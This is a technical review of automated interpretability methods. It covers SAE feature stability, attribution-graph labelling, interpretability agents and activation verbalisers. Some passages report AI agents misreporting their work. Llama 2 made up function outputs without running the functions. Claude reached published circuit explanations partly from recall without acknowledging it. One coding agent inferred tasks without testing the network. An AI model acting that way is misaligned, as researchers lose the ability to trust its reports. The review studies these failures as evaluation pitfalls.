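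Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each important feature that lies outside the main component. In four models, this did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

Massive activations also inflate variance explained, the usual measure of how well an SAE reconstructs activations. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance, but it failed to explain a third of the variance outside the main component, which made up only about 0.1% of the total.

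The remedy is to remove the main component before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to at least 73%. In Pythia-1.4B, it also raised the AUC on an automated test of the descriptions of the 100 most important features from 0.55, little better than guessing, to 0.73. Scores on this test improved in most of the models tested but fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

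This problem mostly affects SAEs that limit how many features can fire but not how strongly. An SAE with a penalty on the sum of its activations would avoid the split in the example, because the two features' activations of about 7.1 each add up to more than the 10 that a single feature along the main direction needs. Released SAEs for Gemma 2, Llama and GPT-2 showed little difference between the two ways of measuring variance, partly because some developers rescale the activations first. Even after the remedy, only 44–68% of all features recurred in another run.

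### Controls and current practice

No single control catches all of these errors, and researchers use some of them much more often than others.

| Control | What it can reveal | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled or random descriptions | A judge that ignores the description | Fairly common in research papers |
| Networks or SAEs with random weights | High scores without learning | Occasional |
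| Hard negatives (inactive texts similar to the active ones) | Descriptions that are too broad | Rare, as most tests choose inactive texts at random |
| Several corpora | Meanings that hold for only one kind of text | Rare |
| Interventions | Features that are active but have little effect | Part of some test suites, but not of the usual explanation scores |

Shuffling the descriptions is the easiest control because it only requires running the judge a second time. It would not have caught the wrong description for the years 2000 and 2001, because that description would easily outscore a description of some other neuron. It also doesn't show how well a judge could score just from how the items were constructed, so Chen recommends also publishing the score of the best rule that ignores the description.

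Using random networks as baselines takes more work, because researchers have to train another SAE on each one. *Jumping Ahead* used an easier baseline, an untrained SAE, but in 2025 Heap and colleagues were still calling for random baselines to become routine.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues suggested hard negatives in 2024, but Korznikov and colleagues still used random inactive texts in their automated tests, as did Delisle and Tan. Each team also trained its SAEs on a single collection of text, five years after Bolukbasi and colleagues had recommended testing on several.

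SAEBench and FADE both include interventions, and one of SAEBench's is the fact-editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used. But the SAE with nearly random directions passed that test, and ablation picked out features in GPT-2 that did not appear in a second training run. An intervention is therefore more convincing when researchers also run it on a random baseline and repeat it with a separately trained SAE.

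## Describing circuits with a fixed procedure

To explain a circuit, researchers need accurate descriptions of its neurons or features, but they also need to know what each component does for a given input and how the components affect one another. Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Knowing that a neuron fires on "Dallas" doesn't show whether it helps the model recall Texas or promotes the answer "Austin" directly. Researchers at first worked out these roles and interactions by hand, but several teams have since automated much of the work.

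### Labelling attribution graphs by hand

An attribution graph shows which components contributed to a model's output on one prompt and how strongly they affected one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) built such graphs by replacing a model's MLP neurons with the features of a cross-layer transcoder. A cross-layer transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts the outputs of the MLPs instead of rebuilding its own input. Each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later layer.

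The replacement is imperfect. In an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder led to the same next token as the original neurons on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add terms that correct the errors, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and its features affect one another linearly. The connection from feature s to feature t has the strength

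A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is how fast the input to t rises with it. The connections into a feature add up to its total input. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain.

A person then reads example texts that activate each feature, labels the features, and groups those with similar roles into supernodes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, including for the question about Dallas. In their graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which promoted the answer "Austin". "Capital" features activated features that promote the names of capitals, and these also promoted "Austin". The model also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

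The researchers fixed the labels first, then checked the graph by changing the supernodes in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals instead. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

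Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) say in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that fully labelling a graph can take a researcher one to two hours. It can take much longer the first time. The blog post *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes several days spent annotating activations for the Dallas prompt by hand. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

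### What each neuron responds to and promotes

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the process from tracing to labelling. Their system builds circuits from a model's own MLP neurons, because an earlier study had found that such circuits can be about as sparse as those made of SAE features. They tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the Dallas question and similar ones about other American cities.

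ADAG first finds the neurons that contribute to the answer. It adds up the scores of the five most likely next tokens to get a total, Y, and calculates each neuron's attribution:

attribution = n × ∂Y/∂n

where n is the neuron's activation and ∂Y/∂n is how fast Y rises with it. ADAG keeps the neurons whose attribution exceeds 0.5% of Y. To make the calculation linear, it treats each non-linear function as multiplication by a constant that matches the function's effect on this prompt.

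It then describes each neuron's role with an attribution profile, which consists of two lists:

- input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂n/∂xᵢ
- output contribution to answer j = n × ∂yⱼ/∂n

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and yⱼ is the score of a possible answer. The first list shows which words in the prompt made the neuron fire, and the second shows which answers it promoted or suppressed. In the small car network, when wheels and windows are both present, neuron A has an input attribution of 1 × 2 = 2 for each. Its output contribution to the car score is also 1 × 2 = 2.

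People who label features usually look at the words on which a feature fires and the tokens it directly promotes. Arora and colleagues found that this approach often misses distant causes and effects. They took 128 neurons from each layer and calculated input attributions on the web text that activated them most strongly. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of what made a neuron fire only in the first three layers. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token more than half the time. These results leave out the token that marks the start of a text, which received most of the attribution in later layers.

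### Grouping the neurons

ADAG groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the prompt and have the same effect on the answer. For each pair of neurons, it calculates the cosine similarity of their input attributions, a, and of their output contributions, b. A cosine similarity is 1 when two lists have the same pattern, 0 when the patterns are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. ADAG replaces negative values with 0 and takes the harmonic mean:

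similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean is high only when both values are high. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with an input similarity of 0.9, but affect the answers in mostly opposite ways, with an output similarity of −0.5. The ordinary mean would be 0.2, and the harmonic mean is 0. If their effects were nearly unrelated, with an output similarity of 0.1, the ordinary mean would be 0.5 and the harmonic mean only 0.18. It is important to keep opposing neurons apart because their effects would partly cancel if researchers changed them together.

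ADAG averages the similarity between two neurons over all the prompts in which both are part of the circuit. It then applies spectral clustering, and each cluster becomes a supernode. Arora and colleagues compared this method with alternatives on the questions about capitals, using three measures. Imbalance is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their average. The silhouette score is 1 when clusters are well separated, around 0 when they overlap, and negative when many neurons are closer to another cluster than to their own. The third measure is the share of pairs within a cluster whose output contributions all have opposite signs. The table shows results for 64 clusters.

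| Method | Imbalance | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised (ADAG) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalised | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, not normalised | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, not normalised | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| k-means on the combined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

The ordinary-mean rows replace negative similarities with 0 after averaging, and the normalised methods adjust for each neuron's total similarity to the others. Normalising mattered much more than the choice of mean. With 16 clusters, the ordinary mean gave more evenly sized clusters than the harmonic mean (0.25 against 0.34), but it mixed more opposing neurons (1.3% against 0.1%). ADAG's silhouette score of 0.19 is low, so many of its clusters overlap. None of these measures tests whether the clusters match the groups a person would make.

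### Describing and testing the supernodes

ADAG averages the attribution profiles of the neurons in each supernode and describes inputs and outputs separately. For inputs, it uses the explainer and simulator that Choi and colleagues trained to describe single neurons, but with attributions in place of activations. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 describes which answers the supernode promotes or suppresses, then predicts the contributions from that description alone. As with single neurons, ADAG scores several descriptions by correlation and keeps the best. Another model summarises the input and output descriptions as a short label.

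The researchers tested this step on eight supernodes that people had already made for the Dallas question. An expert described each supernode using the same information as the explainer, and the same simulators scored both sets of descriptions. On inputs, the automatic descriptions had a mean correlation of 0.774 and the expert's had 0.779. On outputs, the automatic descriptions had a mean of 0.812 and the expert's had 0.648, with the automatic description scoring higher for seven supernodes and tying on the eighth. Only one expert took part, and each automatic description was the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score. The scores also came from the prompts used to write the descriptions, so they don't measure how well the descriptions would work on new prompts.

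Some of ADAG's descriptions of its clusters were garbled. One input description mentioned locations beginning with "Wichita" or "Vergonza", although Vergonza is not an American city. The labels were also sometimes inconsistent. The paper calls the same cluster "Los Angeles California" in one list and "state tokens" in another.

Removing a cluster tests its label more directly. On the Dallas question, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%, and for most clusters, removal made little difference. Removing "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas". Removing "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing a cluster labelled as suppressing southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%, as expected. On a similar question whose answer is Atlanta, the model preferred "Georgia", and of the clusters listed, only removing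 "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the most likely answer.

They also used ADAG to study a prompt that sometimes led Llama to give harmful medical advice. Removing one supernode, labelled as a safety response, raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, while removing another lowered it to 12%. ADAG therefore found groups of neurons that strongly affect this behaviour. But removing a third supernode, which also had a label about safety, eliminated the harmful answers. Its label had suggested that removing it would increase them, and so had its attribution, which was higher on versions of the prompt that produced fewer harmful answers.

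### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to several related prompts. They first released the method in November 2025, before ADAG. Starting from an attribution graph, a language model writes four or five short probes about the concepts in the original prompt, such as a sentence naming the capital of Texas. Fixed rules then give each feature one of four roles:

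- A dictionary feature fires most strongly on the same word in at least 80% of the probes.
- A concept feature fires on several related words, such as a painter's name and the title of a painting.
- A relationship feature is active across much of the text.
- A "say X" feature fires on words such as "is" or "the", just before the word X.

The rules combine features with the same role and name into a supernode. On the Dallas prompt, one feature fired on "is", which could mean it detects that word. In the probes it fired on different words, but usually just before "capital", so the rules named it "say capital". A researcher can trace each decision to a particular threshold, which isn't possible with a label written by a language model. However, probe prompting only infers from where a feature fires that it promotes a word, while ADAG estimates the feature's effect on the output directly.

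Birardi and Paulo tested the supernodes in Gemma 2 2B by trying to swap one answer for another. To change the answer from one state's capital to another's, they suppressed the features for the first state and amplified those for the second. The swap succeeded for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for features chosen only for their influence in the graph. Swaps succeeded for 77.8% of pairs on questions about who wrote the book in which a character appears, but for only 18.9% on questions about a painter's first name.

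To get these rates, the researchers took the best of seven combinations of supernodes for each pair and tuned the strength of the change when the default failed. For the state capitals, the best single combination at the default strength succeeded for 43.6% of pairs. The researchers gave the random features a similar advantage by taking the best of three random sets and tuning the strength for those too.

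The automatic supernodes could be compared with human ones only on the Dallas graph. Amplifying features from the automatic supernodes changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states. The human supernodes worked for 38, but each attempt amplified only about four features on average, compared with 97 for the automatic ones. Shuffling the human labels among the same features reduced the successes to zero, so the labels contained information that a list of important features would not.

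### Grouping written descriptions

Patel and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which GPT-5 mini describes each feature in a graph, then sorts the descriptions into supernodes. It receives the prompt and the model's likely answers, but not the connections between features or their positions in the text.

They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated for Gemma 2 2B. In one test, a language model read a supernode's description and picked which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a member of that supernode. It was right 80.8% of the time for supernodes the method had made from the 50 most influential features, and 66.6% of the time for supernodes made by people. When it had to pick texts that activated a member of the supernode instead, it scored 81.7% and 81.8%. These tests show that the supernodes are coherent, but not that their members work together in the circuit.

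The method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. The cost ranged from about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph to 60 cents for a larger one. At that price, researchers can also search for interesting graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, used another model to select ten, and found two of those worth reporting. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to show how the model calculates the answer.

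### Approximations and manual choices

ADAG still needs a person to choose the number of clusters. Arora and colleagues used 64 for capitals, 20 for medical advice and 256 for two-digit addition, but they give no rule for choosing the number on a new task. Too few clusters could combine different roles, and too many could split one role across several labels.

The tracing is also a linear approximation around one prompt. Both ADAG and the original attribution graphs treat the attention patterns as fixed, so the tracing can show that information about Texas moved to the end of the question, but not why the attention heads moved it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to such graphs.

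Using a transcoder can introduce another error. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post, describes a toy model in which cross-layer transcoders turned a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step calculations. The sum matched the toy model's behaviour but hid how the model worked, and the usual sparsity penalties could encourage this. That would be a serious problem for questions such as whether a model recalls Texas before Austin. ADAG avoids this error by tracing the model's own neurons.

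All three automated methods have been tested mostly on questions with one intermediate fact, and the few other tests of ADAG found problems. For 18 + 24, ADAG found clusters that respond to even sums or to sums near 42, but removing or doubling any one of them did not change the model's answer. In Qwen3 32B, removing a cluster labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%, so the cluster's role was much broader than its label. ADAG follows the same steps whatever it finds, so when a test contradicts a label, a person or an agent that can plan its own experiments has to find out why.

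## Agents that design their own experiments

An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses which experiments to run on a network based on the results of earlier ones. It states one or more hypotheses about what a component does and picks an input or an intervention that could prove them wrong. It then uses the result to keep, revise or drop each hypothesis, and designs the next test. OpenAI's 2023 project included one round of this, in which GPT-4 wrote new sentences containing "all" and changed its explanation to "not all". An agent can go through many rounds and, unlike a fixed procedure such as ADAG, can follow up an unexpected result.

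### Functions with a known answer

Checking an agent's work on real neurons is difficult because nobody has the correct descriptions. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) therefore provides more than 2,000 small functions whose behaviour was specified in advance. A thousand of them work on numbers and a thousand on strings of letters. An agent can choose inputs and read the outputs, but it can't see the code.

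The remaining functions imitate parts of a language model. Some prompt a model called Vicuna to answer 1 if a word is associated with a hidden concept and 0 if it isn't, then return p₁/(p₀ + p₁), where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. Others map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital. Some of these mapping functions return "undefined" for one region, to test whether the agent notices the exception.

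In one run, the hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4 began with six common words, of which only "car" scored high (0.98). In the next two rounds, "bus" scored 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41 and "train" 0.13, while "airplane" and "boat" scored almost 0. After a last round with words such as "motorcycle" and "helicopter", GPT-4 concluded that the function responded to ground transport vehicles. This is slightly too broad because it includes trains, despite the low score for "train".

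In another run, the function dropped from 9.7 to 0.7 near x = 6. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, which showed the drop clearly, but then wrongly reported that it happened between −6 and 0.

To score a written description, a separate model picks which of three examples fits it, so guessing succeeds a third of the time. The table compares an agent working alone, a one-pass method that describes a fixed set of ten inputs, and an agent that starts from those ten inputs and then runs its own experiments.

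| Functions | Model | Agent alone | One pass | Agent starting from the ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Concepts | GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relations | GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Relations | GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The paper describes agents as outperforming non-interactive methods, but for GPT-4 the table supports this only for relations. The one-pass method had an advantage because people had chosen its ten inputs, two of which always fitted the function. An agent working alone had the most trouble finding a first input that worked. It tended to start with words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing if the concept is arachnids.

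The researchers also asked the agents for code that reproduced the numeric and string functions. GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions. Llama 2 often made up a function's outputs without running it.

### Image neurons and SAE features

MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (2024), applies the loop to image networks. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, GPT-4V receives a question, such as what a certain neuron responds to, and a set of tools. It can retrieve the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images from a text prompt, edit an image, have another copy of the model describe one, and save the results for later rounds. If a neuron fires on photographs of dogs on grass, for example, the agent can edit out the dog and see whether the activation falls.

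MAIA's developers compared its neuron descriptions with those from MILAN and from people using MAIA's tools. For each of the three descriptions, a language model wrote seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven that should not. Another copy of the model then read each description and picked, from all 42 prompts, the seven most likely to activate the neuron and the seven least likely. If the description is good, images made from the first seven should activate the neuron much more than images made from the second seven. Unlike CoSy's scores, this test can catch descriptions that are too narrow, because the 42 prompts include some written from the other descriptions.

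On artificial neurons with known labels, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to those written by people. MAIA was also used on a network trained on pictures of dogs, where it selected neurons that predicted a breed regardless of the background. A simple classifier trained on only those neurons did better on the test set than one trained on all the neurons.

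An independent comparison was less favourable to MAIA. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid people to judge which images fitted each description, then correlated their answers with the neuron's activations. Earlier studies had shown raters only the images that activated the neuron most strongly, but this one estimated the correlation over the whole dataset. The best method overall was Linear Explanations, which runs no experiments and describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. It outperformed MAIA and the other recent methods based on language models. Correlation may suit a weighted sum, since the weights can predict how strongly a neuron fires as well as whether it fires.

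Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent that explains SAE features in language models. GPT-5 reads the ten excerpts that activate a feature most and writes four hypotheses. It then writes a test sentence for each hypothesis, and the system measures how strongly the sentence activates the feature. Based on the result, GPT-5 accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries another sentence. Finally, it combines the accepted hypotheses, so the description of a polysemantic feature can have several parts.

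The experiments often narrowed a description. Neuronpedia's one-pass method described one feature as responding to English contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and concluded that it responded only to "can't". SAGE also confirmed that a sentence about a door lock did not activate another feature, which responded to locks in computer code.

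Han and colleagues compared the two methods on ten features from each of four layers in three models, using GPT-5 and the same excerpts for both. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from the description that activate the feature more than half as strongly as the best original excerpt does. Predictive accuracy is the usual simulation score on new excerpts. The table averages the results over the four layers.

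| Model | Generative, one pass | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one pass | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE's large gain is in generative accuracy, the measure that most resembles its own loop, which searches for sentences that activate the feature. Like other scores on generated inputs, generative accuracy doesn't penalise narrow descriptions, and SAGE's tend to be narrow. The smaller predictive gain is therefore the safer estimate of how much the experiments helped. The experiments use about 26,500 tokens for each round of the loop, more than scoring a finished description by fuzzing takes.

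### An agent on six published circuits

Circuits are a harder test than single units because an agent must also find out which components work together. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues gave an agent the components of six circuits that other researchers had already explained, to see whether it would reach the same explanations.

| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
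|---|---|---|---|
| Naming who receives an object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Naming who receives an object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Giving an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Completing a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recalling the colour of an object | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recalling which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

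The agent, Claude Opus 4.1, analysed one component at a time. It had 20 prompts for each task and three main tools:

- The logit lens multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's final output matrix, after normalising it, to show which tokens it promotes.
- Patching lets the agent test a component with activations from prompts that it can write itself.
- Attention patterns show which earlier tokens a head attends to.

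One head in GPT-2 small was first tested on sentences like the one about Mary and John. At the final "to", the head attended mostly to the person who would receive the gift and promoted that name. The agent proposed five hypotheses, including that the head responds only to giving, that it finds whoever isn't acting, and that it depends on the order of the names. The agent then tried other verbs, reversed the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head promotes the name of the person who isn't acting, which largely agrees with the published description of a "name mover". It also claimed that the head works only for human names, which isn't in the published description.

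Once every component had a description, Claude sorted them into groups with similar roles, without running any more experiments. Another model, GPT-5, acted as the judge and matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published ones. Haklay and colleagues used three measures:

- Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose descriptions the judge matched to the right published group.
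- Cluster functionality accuracy uses the description of each of the agent's groups. It is the share of the group's components that belong to the published group the judge chose, averaged over the agent's groups.
- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones in the way that gives the most overlap, then takes the share of components that fall in matching groups.

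Suppose the published groups are {a, b, c} and {d, e}, and the agent's are {a, b} and {c, d, e}. Only c is misplaced, so assignment accuracy is 4/5, or 0.8. If the judge matches the agent's groups to the published ones in that order, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and cluster functionality accuracy is 0.83.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds for each analysis of a component. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model a fixed set of results from the same tools, using randomly chosen prompts for patching, and asked for a description in one pass. The agent did about as well as the one-pass version. Both came fairly close to the published explanations, but neither matched them consistently.

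### Why agreement with published work can mislead

Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the comparison, so the tie does not necessarily mean that the agent's experiments added little. Some of the published explanations may be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had labelled one component of Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show it attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this would score lower because its finding disagreed with the published label.

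A similar problem affected the circuit that recalls which object is in a box. The published account puts 40 heads in a single group that fetches the right object. On 500 examples, some of these heads often attended to something else, promoted a wrong object, or lowered the probability of the right answer. A single label may be too simple for heads whose behavior varies with the input.

The scores also don't reflect how a system reached its answer. The agent wrote new prompts to check whether its hypotheses held beyond the original sentences, which the one-pass system could not do. Both get the same score if they produce the same description, even though the agent has better evidence for it.

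A system can also reach the published answer by recalling it rather than from evidence. When asked about the name-recalling circuit in GPT-2 small without tools or web access, Claude listed the heads and their roles, including all three name movers and all four heads that suppress the repeated name. GPT-5, the judge, recalled parts of the same circuit. This recall was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analyses and usually didn't use the published terms. It also made mistakes in its descriptions despite knowing the answers.

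A separate problem is that an agent can score well with a well-informed guess. Claude said it didn't recognise the circuit for objects in boxes, but it could still propose a mechanism broadly like the published one, because there are few plausible ways to solve such a simple task.

To find out how much Claude relied on the evidence, the researchers corrupted the tool results for the name task:

result given to Claude = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

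Accuracy changed little until α reached about 0.7, then fell sharply for both systems, so memory alone can't explain the scores. Below that point, Claude may have been drawing on memory or may still have seen the real pattern through the noise. The test also can't rule out a mixture, in which a noisy view of the right attention pattern is enough for Claude to recall the published role.

### Swapping components that should do the same job

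Haklay and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped the weights for where a head attends (KQ) separately from those for what it passes on (OV). The distance between two heads is

distance = ½ (√JSD(KQ swap) + √JSD(OV swap))

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap. They calculated this for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 prompts per task.

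They then computed a silhouette score for each grouping, which is the average of (b − a) / max(a, b) over all heads. Here a is a head's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 would score 0.33.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
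| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups score well above random ones, which suggests the measure detects something real. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the published ones (rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.74). For Pythia-160M, there was almost no relationship (0.03). On this measure too, the agent had no consistent advantage over the one-pass system.

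However, even the published groups score no higher than 0.21, so their members are far from interchangeable. One possible reason is that two heads can play the same role in different layers while reading and writing along different directions, so swapping their weights would disrupt the model. Two heads with little influence on the output would score as similar whatever they do. The measure covers only attention heads, and it scores the grouping without checking the descriptions, so a coherent group with the wrong label would still score well. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

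### Circuits with known explanations

Memorisation is less of a problem if the circuits are new and their explanations are known from how they were built. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a benchmark of 84 such circuits with 163 components. Each circuit began as a short program for a task such as counting or sorting. Software compiled the program into a transformer, and further training then made the weights look more like an ordinary model's while keeping each component's role. The benchmark leaves out the task of recalling names because agents may know the published answer.

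In one circuit, the model outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x". An MLP in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. The agent receives a few inputs and outputs and a list of the components. It has to assign each component one of five roles, describe what the component does, and work out the overall task.

Khan and colleagues built an agent called HyVE, which studies one component at a time. It writes and runs code to observe the component, proposes a hypothesis, then designs and runs an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to three in all. Two language models scored the agent's written answers, and the researchers kept the lower score. These scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample of ten tasks.

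| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task description | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The role scores look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 components share one role, so an agent that always chose that role would score 0.44. The description scores are a better measure of whether an agent understands a component, and they are much lower.

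The agents had less trouble forming hypotheses than planning how to test them. On the sample of ten tasks, people rated how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations, from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini averaged 1.94. On the same scale, the plans for testing those hypotheses averaged 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude.

An agent's plan can fail by testing only part of a claim. One agent studying a circuit that detects spam keywords proposed that an MLP combined information from earlier tokens. An MLP processes each token separately, so it couldn't have gathered that information itself. The agent planned to patch the MLP on spam words and ablate one neuron, which would show that the MLP mattered but not where its information came from.

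Good plans also failed when the code didn't run. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code produced errors, so it left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini. Typical mistakes were using arrays of the wrong shape, misusing the software library, and miscounting token positions because of the extra token at the start. Better software tools might prevent many of these errors, but they wouldn't correct a badly designed test.

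Removing the validation stage lowered task accuracy by 14 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Claude, but by only 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. Much of each score therefore comes from observation and a reasonable first guess. On 31 tasks, Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, identified the overall task as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model (77%), but it ran an intervention in only 15 of them. In four, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network, so a correct task description is weak evidence that an agent has understood the circuit.

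Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in an ordinary language model, Llama 3 8B. Some of the circuit's ten components seem to carry the answer when viewed through the logit lens but have little effect when removed. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly correctly. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got only one right and seven wrong, mainly because it treated any component whose output pointed to the answer as helping to produce it.

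## Models trained to put activations into words

An activation verbaliser is a language model that receives an activation vector from the subject model and describes in text the information the vector contains. Researchers put a placeholder token in the verbaliser's prompt, replace the token's embedding with the activation, and let the verbaliser write a continuation. Neuron descriptions, circuit labels and agents' reports instead use indirect evidence, such as the texts that activate a component or the results of an experiment.

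Two methods from 2024, SelfIE and Patchscopes, needed no training. Both insert an activation into a prompt template and use an ordinary language model's reply as the interpretation. For example, the prompt could ask for the meaning of a word, with the activation replacing that word's embedding. But ordinary models are not trained on inputs where a middle-layer activation replaces an embedding. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model for the task works much better.

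### Questions with known answers

LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about activations from a conversation. The researchers know the right answers because an instruction in the conversation determines them. In one conversation, the user asks for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The training question is how the assistant engages the user, and the right answer mentions such paradoxes.

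Activation oracles answer questions in the same way, but they first learn a more general task, such as reproducing the tokens that came before an activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that these oracles can recover secrets that the subject model learned in fine-tuning and that never appear in the conversation.

Both methods can train only on facts that researchers already know. An oracle trained on questions about a conversation's topic has to generalise when asked whether the model suspects it is being tested. The question can also suggest a plausible answer. If a researcher asks whether a model believes the user is Russian, the oracle can guess without using the activation.

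Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10%. One oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks. The researchers used a single narrow dataset, which probably made these problems worse.

### Labelling features from their directions

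Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained language models to describe SAE features. They add a feature's direction to the activations of several prompt tokens at one layer:

h′ = h + α n̄ v̂

Here v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, n̄ is the average length of the activations at those tokens, and α sets the strength. A language model filters out unreliable feature descriptions from Neuronpedia, and the later layers are then trained to write the remaining ones. The trained model can describe a new feature without example texts, so the subject model doesn't have to be run over a large corpus for every new SAE.

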